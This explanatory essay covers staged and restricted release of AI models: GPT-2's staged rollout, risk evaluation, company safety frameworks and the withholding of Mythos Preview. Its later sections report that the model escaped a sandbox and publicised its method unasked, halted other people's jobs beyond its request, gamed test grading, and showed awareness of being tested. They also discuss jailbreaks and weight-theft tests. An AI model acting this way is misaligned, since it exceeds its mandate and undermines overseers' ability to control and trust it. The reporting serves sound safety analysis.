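# Staged and restricted release of powerful AI models, and public education about their risks

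## Forms of release and how staged release began

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and the company gave access only to a limited set of partner organisations, for defensive security work.

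Every developer of a powerful model has to decide what to release, to whom and when. Developers usually choose general release, in which anyone who signs up or pays can use the model through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. In a restricted release, only selected users get access, whether or not the developer plans to widen it. In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps and makes a decision before each one. Restricted and staged release often overlap, since a restricted group can serve as the first stage. In any form of release, what the developer hands over largely determines whether it can correct a mistake afterwards.

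A developer can release a model by distributing its weights or by letting people use it over the internet. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. They are stored in a file that is as easy to copy as any other, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model, train it further and pass it on without the developer knowing. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, which run the model on users' requests and send back the answers.

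The difference matters because it affects which safeguards, the measures that limit misuse of a model, remain in place. Some are built into the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filters on requests and answers or the monitoring of accounts, operate outside the model. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can often train the refusals away.

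### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, based on the systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, whereas public argument tends to treat release as a choice between open and closed. The last column below adds whether the developer can later withdraw access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer end access? |
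|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher | There is none to end |
| Gradual or staged | A series of releases over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Depends on what each stage hands over |
| Hosted | A website or chat window | Midjourney, ChatGPT | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Requests from other software, sometimes limited retraining | The original GPT-3 | Yes |
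| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J | No |

Further down the table, outside researchers can examine more and the developer has less control. Staged release fits a little awkwardly in the list because the other five levels describe the access outsiders have at a given moment, while staged release is a sequence over time that can include any of them.

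Solaiman treats the question of who gets access separately. A developer can "gate" hosted, API or downloadable access by admitting only selected people. Gating works best where the developer also runs the servers, because it can revoke an account. It is unreliable for downloads, because a user can share a login or send the file to a colleague. A leak can also defeat a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

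### Access that a developer can take back

For anyone unsure about a model's risks, the important distinction is between hosting the model and letting people download it. Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that a model is both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which people can use. Publishing the weights gives people both. Structured access is Shevlane's term for a controlled interaction in which people can use the tool without getting the information needed to rebuild or alter it.

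Such an arrangement needs use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. These can be technical, such as a filter or a model that never learned a dangerous skill, or procedural. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could turn away applicants who plan to use the model for it, which is much simpler than removing medicine from the training data. The arrangement also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain or copy the model can discard the use controls.

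Holding back part of the information is a weak substitute. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the final code needed to generate text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not generate text with it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model. No amount of disclosure would have allowed only harmless uses.

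Hosted access also lets a developer restrict a model after release. It can close an account, tighten a filter, lower the number of requests a user may make, or switch the model off. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list much the same controls and note that the developer loses all of them for any copy that someone has downloaded. Measures such as expiring licence keys or encrypted weights can give the developer some control over models that run on the user's own hardware, but Shevlane expects them to be less secure than the hosted equivalent.

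Even hosted access is only partly reversible. A developer that closes it cannot take back the text, code or knowledge of software flaws that users have already obtained. Users can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, which is one reason for developers to cap the number of requests. Still, while the risks remain unclear, developers have a good reason to start with hosted access, because they can publish the weights later but cannot withdraw them once published.

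### What staging is for, and what it costs

The most obvious purpose of staging is to limit misuse. A small group of known users contains fewer people with bad intentions, and the developer can trace what they do. This protection lasts only as long as nobody else offers an equivalent model.

Staged release can also give defenders time. In the Mythos case, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page describes a "head start" for organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The extra time helps little unless the people who need to prepare get access, or at least a warning, and have the staff to act on it.

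Another purpose is to learn from small-scale use before large-scale use. This is in some tension with limiting misuse, because carefully vetted partners can teach a developer about errors and legitimate demand but are a poor guide to how criminals would behave. A developer that wants to learn about misuse has to monitor a wider group or commission people to attempt it.

Finally, staging lets a developer stop partway through a release. A developer that hosts the model can withdraw it, while one that has published the weights can only withhold the next version. The option to stop is useful only if the developer is prepared to use it, and it helps to write down beforehand what result would lead to a halt.

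One drawback of delaying a release is that people who could have used the model well go without it in the meantime. This loss is harder to see than an incident of misuse, so a developer that counts only incidents will tend to wait too long.

Restricted release also makes access unequal. Solaiman is concerned that it concentrates power. A few wealthy companies already have the data and computing resources to build these systems, and restricting release lets them decide who else may benefit from or study them. Shevlane replies that when everyone has a copy of a model, each person is free to use it but has no say over how others use it, so a real sharing of power would need collective rules on access. Shevlane adds that the people who gain most from freely available technology are often those who already have power, since an employee, for example, cannot use a worker-surveillance system on the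 boss.

These replies weaken the assumption that open release spreads power evenly, but they don't resolve the complaint that a company chooses who benefits. Shevlane's answer to that complaint was oversight by governments or independent bodies, which in 2022 was largely a proposal. In September 2026 Toh and Jain made a similar proposal, that regulators take over sorting users into tiers of access.

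Restricting access also reduces outside scrutiny. Researchers who can only send questions to a model cannot examine its inner workings, and a small group of testers will miss things that a larger one finds. In an example from Solaiman's survey, Meta put up a public demonstration of its language model Galactica and took it down within three days, after members of the public had pointed out risks such as disinformation. Shevlane suggests that developers could recover some of this scrutiny by running outside researchers' analysis tools on the hidden model and returning the results. This would help, but the developer would still choose which tools to run.

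### The release of GPT-2

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt in fairly coherent paragraphs. At the time, AI researchers usually published their trained models, but OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

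OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses that concerned the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

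At this point OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. The idea of a staged release appeared in May, when, as MIT Technology Review reported that August, the company revised its stance. OpenAI now planned to release a family of models gradually, so that people could assess each one and its effects before the next. There were four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which here means roughly the number of weights:

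- February 2019: 124 million
- May 2019: 355 million
- August 2019: 774 million
- November 2019: 1.5 billion, the full model

(OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.) Anyone could download each version as it came out. OpenAI considered four factors in deciding on the May release, but gave no formula for weighing them: how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish something similar, what uses and misuses it had observed, and how much demand there was for beneficial purposes.

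Between stages, Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the standard terms, which barred commercial use and required a progress update every four weeks. Partners had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. This narrow veto shows how restricted access can give a developer some control over research about its own product.

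The same report, in its November 2019 version, contains the evidence on which OpenAI released the full model.

OpenAI staff had monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or attacks. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention around the launch, which was awkward for OpenAI because it had publicised its fears. They also acknowledged that such monitoring would probably not detect sophisticated criminal groups or states, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

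To test what a determined group could do, the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writings. The resulting models produced text that mostly kept to the ideology of the writings they were trained on. GPT-2 could therefore be misused, though OpenAI had not seen anyone do so.

In the Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how credible readers found news stories by the three larger versions of GPT-2. Each version wrote stories from the opening sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the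 last two was not statistically significant. OpenAI reported in August that, in earlier work by the same researchers, 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles. A person had helped to select the GPT-2 articles, so the 72% figure reflects what GPT-2 could do with human assistance.

The detection results were the least reassuring. OpenAI built a classifier that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, in a test with equal numbers of human and machine samples. It would be much less useful on a real platform. If 1 post in 100 were machine-written and the detector were wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. About five flags in six would be false alarms. OpenAI had estimated in August that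 a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The detectors were also fairly easy to evade. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, an earlier detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

OpenAI released the full model anyway. It wrote in its announcement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that the small gain in credibility over the August version made it more inclined to go ahead. This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already make possible. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI was comparing the full model with its own model from three months earlier. A developer that compares each stage only with the previous one may never assess the combined risk of all the stages.

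### What the critics said

Academic language researchers mostly disliked the original decision. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that they generally saw nothing special in GPT-2 and no reason for OpenAI to withhold it except publicity. In posts that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, called the decision the "opposite of open", and Mark Riedl objected that withholding the model inflated its reputation while preventing others from replicating the work.

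The objection about replication has held up better than the dismissal of the model. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about the full version without a partnership or the money to rebuild it. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called GROVER, made a version of this objection based on defense. They argued that a generator is the best detector of its own output, so defenders need the generator. OpenAI's results were partly evidence against this, because its best detector used RoBERTa, a language model that others had already published and that does not generate text. But training that detector required samples from GPT-2, and OpenAI had published a large set of them in May.

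OpenAI also had defenders. Some critics had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made images easy to fake but had not ruined public life. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Neither side had measurements in February, but the staged release did produce some.

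### GPT-2 as evidence about staging

The episode showed that staging was workable. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months without a reported leak, and used the time to obtain research that would otherwise have come after release or not at all. The GROVER team and Hugging Face followed by withholding their larger models, and AI21 Labs limited a release to the size OpenAI had already made public.

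The absence of visible misuse does not show that the delay prevented harm. It could also mean that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, or that misuse took place where OpenAI could not see it. Similar models that other groups published before November might have served as a comparison, but Solaiman and colleagues thought it unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two language models that perform differently.

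The head start was also effectively shorter than nine months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published their version that month, after spending about $50,000 on computing. By November larger models than GPT-2 were public, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release partly to provide a test case. The length of a staged release depends on competitors at least as much as on the developer's schedule.

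The episode also did not test the option to stop. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it never specified how much misuse would be enough, and no stage led to a halt. OpenAI could not have withdrawn a version anyway, because it published the weights at every stage. Shevlane classes the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because limiting a model's size is a very imprecise way to control its use and OpenAI did not control how people modified the versions they downloaded.

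In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and instead offered approved users access through an API, reviewing sensitive applications case by case. Its motives were partly commercial, but the arrangement also let OpenAI widen access and still cut off users who broke the rules.

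## Judging whether a model is too risky for general release

Before general release, a developer has to judge how much additional harm the model could cause and whether the benefits justify it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of steps in established risk management. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe it would be, compares the result with the criteria, and then reduces the risk until it is acceptable. The order matters because a developer that chooses its criteria after seeing the test results can usually find some that the model meets.

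### Naming the harm

Before testing whether a model is dangerous, a developer has to describe who might cause harm, what they would try to do, which step they cannot manage today, and how bad the result would be. Risk assessors call this description a threat model. The developer can use it to set in advance a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer will add safeguards or hold back the model.

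OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets one such threshold. A model reaches it if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A test for this threshold would therefore recruit people with that background and compare the model's help with that of 2021 tools.

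Companies set very high thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers only "catastrophic" risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. These thresholds keep attention on the worst outcomes, but a model can do a great deal of damage without reaching them. A wave of attacks on hospital computers, for example, might not meet either definition. Developers therefore also need a way to judge lesser harms, and neither company's policy provides much of one.

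### Testing what the model can do

Automated tests are the cheapest way to judge a model's risk. The developer gives the model a set of questions or tasks, and a program scores the answers. OpenAI runs such tests on every model its framework covers, and decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear or worrying, its reviewers can ask for a slower investigation by outside experts or in a laboratory. Testers generally use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might get past the released model's refusals.

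Automated tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. If a model cannot answer basic questions about viruses, it will not guide anyone through making one. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because making a virus includes steps that the test leaves out. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, scored 0.574 on a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Yet Anthropic found that biologists who worked with the model wrote laboratory plans that would have failed.

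That finding came from an uplift trial. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, measured by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no experience of weapons work to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours of working time. Graders scored the protocols out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

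| Group | Size | Mean critical errors (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working without a person | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Anthropic would have treated a mean below 1.8 as notable, but the group did not reach that level, and the best protocol still had two critical errors.

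Trials like this measure a model's risk more directly than a quiz does, but the groups are small. People with Opus 4.6 made more errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, who had four days instead of three to complete their hours, so a difference of about one error may reflect the conditions or chance. Writing a protocol also doesn't test laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts. The participants had PhDs, whereas Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with undergraduate degrees, so evaluators can only infer how much the model would help a novice.

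Developers also use red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its quality. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's uplift from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3, meaning the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model could help with known weapons. To draw the same conclusion about novel weapons, it required a 4 from at least a third of the experts.

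The experts could also explain why the model fell short. It tended to suggest complicated designs rather than practical ones, and it elaborated on flawed ideas when it should have challenged them. Several experts noticed that it helped most in the fields they knew least, though one warned that people may miss errors outside their own field. Red-teaming can show that a dangerous route exists, but if the experts find none, another group with more time still might.

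#### When a test stops informing

A test is saturated when models score so well that their scores no longer distinguish levels of ability. Anthropic had used a set of AI research tasks to rule out the danger that a model could automate AI development. As long as models failed the tasks, Anthropic had evidence that they lacked the necessary skills. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the human reference level on nearly all the tasks. Anthropic therefore cannot use them to determine whether a model is just past that level or close to replacing a research team.

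Anthropic had to rely on weaker evidence. It measured how fast its models' combined benchmark scores were rising and found the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it split the trend. It attributed the change to advances by human researchers, but could not publish the details. It also surveyed 18 employees, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. The most important evidence was the judgement of the executive in charge of the policy, who drew on the company's daily use of the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

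In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. A developer that cannot rule out a danger can similarly apply the safeguards it would use if the model had crossed the threshold.

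Scores can also mislead before a test saturates. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later find better prompts and tools. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Other scores are too high. In one task the model moved the computation outside the timed section, and in another it trained a forecasting system on the grader's answers. Anthropic found these cases by checking the transcripts and left them out of the results.

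### Testing the safeguards

A dangerous ability adds little risk if people who would misuse it cannot use it. To judge whether they can, OpenAI lists the ways each harm could happen, chooses a safeguard for each, and decides how to measure whether it works and what result is good enough. The argument for release can rest on the model refusing harmful requests even under attack, on monitoring that catches misusers before they do too much damage, or on trust in the users. A general release can rely only on refusals and monitoring, because the developer does not know who the users are.

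The main test is to have people attack the model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get it to give help it should refuse. Anthropic has its own staff search for them, pays outsiders who report them, and watches for methods that circulate publicly. A failed search shows only that those people found no jailbreak in the time they had. Anthropic expects its protections to keep working but says it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

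A test report is more useful if it states how much effort an attack took and how widely it works, as well as whether it succeeded. A jailbreak that takes an expert several weeks and unlocks one answer is a limited problem, but one that a novice can copy from a forum and use for any question effectively removes the safeguard until the developer fixes it. The developer also has to say how sure it needs to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 revision, objects that OpenAI never does so. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, which two careful reviewers could interpret very differently.

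### Marginal risk and benefits

Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse because both compare a model with a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021 in its biological threshold, and Anthropic uses 2023 as the baseline for its weapons tests. These fixed baselines measure what AI as a whole has added since then. Marginal risk depends on what a misuser can get today, including competitors' models. A new model can therefore give large uplift over the 2023 baseline but add little risk if three similar models are already on sale.

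Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes the risk its systems add to that of other developers' systems from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The first helps a single company make its decision, while the second shows whether the industry as a whole is acting safely.

The marginal harm of a release can be written as a product:

**added harm = likely misusers with access × rise in their success rate × harm per success**

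This example uses invented numbers. A developer has a model that is good at finding software flaws. If it offers the model to everyone without safeguards, 200 people will use it to attempt a serious attack in the first year. The model would raise their success rate by 10 percentage points, from 5% with the tools they already have to 15%. Each successful attack costs the victims $20 million on average, so the added harm is 200 × 0.10 × $20 million, or $400 million.

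Safeguards stop three-quarters of these people, which leaves 50. If the developer gives access only to vetted organisations, it expects one person to misuse the model, perhaps a dishonest employee. The model also prevents losses, because defenders use it to repair flaws. Safeguards hinder some of that work, and restricted access excludes many defenders, though the chosen partners maintain the most widely used software.

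| Option (invented figures) | Likely misusers | Added harm | Defensive benefit | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release, no safeguards | 200 | $400m | $250m | −$150m |
| General release, with safeguards | 50 | $100m | $200m | +$100m |
| Restricted release | 1 | $2m | $150m | +$148m |

Restricted release is better than general release with safeguards by only $48 million, and the table omits people who would use the model for purposes other than security. If general release with safeguards is worth over $48 million more to them than restricted release, it becomes the better choice.

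The result is even more sensitive to rare disasters. Suppose that one successful attack in 200 costs $10 billion instead of $20 million. The average harm per success rises to about $70 million, and general release with safeguards goes from a gain of $100 million to a loss of about $150 million. Restricted release still yields a gain of about $143 million. Nobody can measure the frequency of such disasters in advance, so the result should be reported as a list of the estimates on which the decision depends.

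Now suppose a competitor has already released an equivalent model without safeguards, and it lets 13% of attackers succeed. The developer's model now adds only 2 percentage points to the attackers' success rate, and the added harm of releasing it without safeguards falls from $400 million to $80 million. But defenders can also use the competitor's model, so the added benefit shrinks too. A developer that counts only the added harm but the full benefit will be too ready to release.

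Marginal reasoning can also hide how small increases in risk add up, a weakness that already appeared in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. If four companies in turn each add 2 percentage points, each can call its own $80 million modest, although together they have added $320 million. This is a good reason to report the total risk alongside the marginal risk.

### What the three companies require

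Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties thresholds to safeguards. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 version, OpenAI's April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons; replacing the scarce experts needed for novel ones; AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage; automating research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, and AI that undermines human control |
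| What crossing one requires | The protections planned for that threshold, and a published analysis of the risk | High: strong security and, for biology and cybersecurity, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Stronger security, and a reasoned case that the risk is acceptable before general release |
| Who signs off | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | Internal governance bodies |
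| If rivals do not hold back | Anthropic promises to delay only in some competitive situations | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions | Google DeepMind says that adopting its protocols may depend on whether others do |

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Outside experts may advise but cannot veto the decisions.

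Developers' clauses about rivals differ in detail. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it ties OpenAI's standard to the least careful developer's. If every developer adopted the same clause, all their safeguards could end up only slightly above a very low level.

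Because it has competitors, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must at least match them. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

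Anthropic also has a check on the marginal argument. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need approval for the risk report from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The report must then also compare Anthropic's models with its competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, though the people who approve it are still part of Anthropic's own governance.

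### Anthropic's move from safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic's written policy used to be stricter. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply the corresponding level, whatever its competitors did.

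Version 3.0 replaced this system on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its released models and some internal ones. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes an analysis of what has changed. Version 3.0 keeps the thresholds but replaces the lists of future safeguards attached to them with a general requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. In its first report, Anthropic rated the risk from each of the four threats it assessed as low or very low, and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

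Anthropic said it changed the policy because one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If it paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. The argument is coherent, but every developer can make it about the others. Anthropic also acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change.

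The most detailed criticism came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Mowshowitz objected that the new policy requires nothing before a release and that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always produce a safety argument that convinces itself, if doing so matters enough to the company. The old levels were useful to outsiders because Anthropic had to follow them even when that became expensive, or else admit that it had not. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the new policy dropped cyberattacks from its list of threats, although OpenAI and Google both test for them.

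Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic answered the complaint about commitments in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day of the change. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. People had nonetheless come to think of the policy as binding. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post said they had good reason to, because Anthropic employees had told the commenter in almost every conversation on the subject that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

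Karnofsky also argues, according to Mowshowitz, that people will write more candidly if a report cannot block a release. This is plausible, since an author who knows that a sentence could stop a product has a reason to soften it. But a candid report may then have no effect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. They valued the new reports but noted that these still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

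Anthropic's later revisions support both sides. In April 2026 it admitted that, on a very literal reading of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" towards novel weapons. It said it would probably reword the threshold, and did so in May. It also revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July, when it wrote that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The new wordings may well describe the dangers better. But a threshold doesn't really bind a company that can reword it as its models approach it, whether or not the company uses safety levels.

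### The Mythos Preview decision

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. The company published its evidence in a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards.

Anthropic first had to decide whether to let its own staff use the model widely. Early signs in training suggested a large jump in ability, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before allowing this. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in the tools that let it act on the company's systems. A team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, which included replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on 24 February.

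The one-day review missed the worst problems. During later testing and internal use, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. In another incident, an employee asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally. One day was too short to catch rare behaviour in long working sessions, and the few testers could not reproduce the variety of real use. Such a review can catch blatant failures, and Anthropic plans to repeat it, but the closely monitored use that followed was more informative.

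The cyber findings led to the decision on outside access. Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. These older tests could measure little further improvement, so Anthropic relied more on practical work. In that work, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and, in many cases, wrote working exploits, code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

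Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 had managed only two exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced exploits reliably and could use four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test setup left out some of the browser's defences, so the result shows skill at one part of an attack, not that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

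In external testing, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. The system card concludes from this and similar exercises that the model could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security. But the simulations had no active defenders. The model also failed in a simulated industrial control environment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated secure environment.

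The most useful result for the release decision is probably that no other frontier model had completed the network attack. This bears on marginal risk because attackers could not get the same help from a competitor's model. The same skills were also valuable to people who repair software, and a few partners could get much of that value without a general release. Anthropic monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because blocking would also have stopped legitimate security work. It planned to block the most dangerous requests in any future general release of a model with strong cyber abilities. The system card does not estimate the number of likely attackers, the rise in their success or the harm per attack, so readers can follow the reasoning but cannot check how large the risk was.

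Anthropic nevertheless concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It thought the risk from novel ones would remain low even after general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It judged the risk from the model's own misbehaviour to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. These ratings cover the threats in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which do not include cyberattacks. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

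By Anthropic's own account, its written criteria would have allowed general release, so its best-known act of restraint was a matter of discretion. Anthropic deserves some credit for not treating the criteria as permission to release the model. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they could not have accused Anthropic of breaking the policy if it had released the model generally.

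OpenAI faced a similar problem a few months later and had a written criterion for it. Its framework has a Critical threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it wrote the framework.

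OpenAI paused the activities that did not meet its new security controls and continued others. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly in response to a separate security incident, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The two August posts list many controls and a plan to revise the framework, but they do not identify any of this as the missing Critical standard, so it was unclear whether OpenAI had complied with the halt clause or set it aside.

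OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model OpenAI's first at the Critical cyber level and the most capable it had broadly deployed. The release was partly restricted. OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* that it would at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

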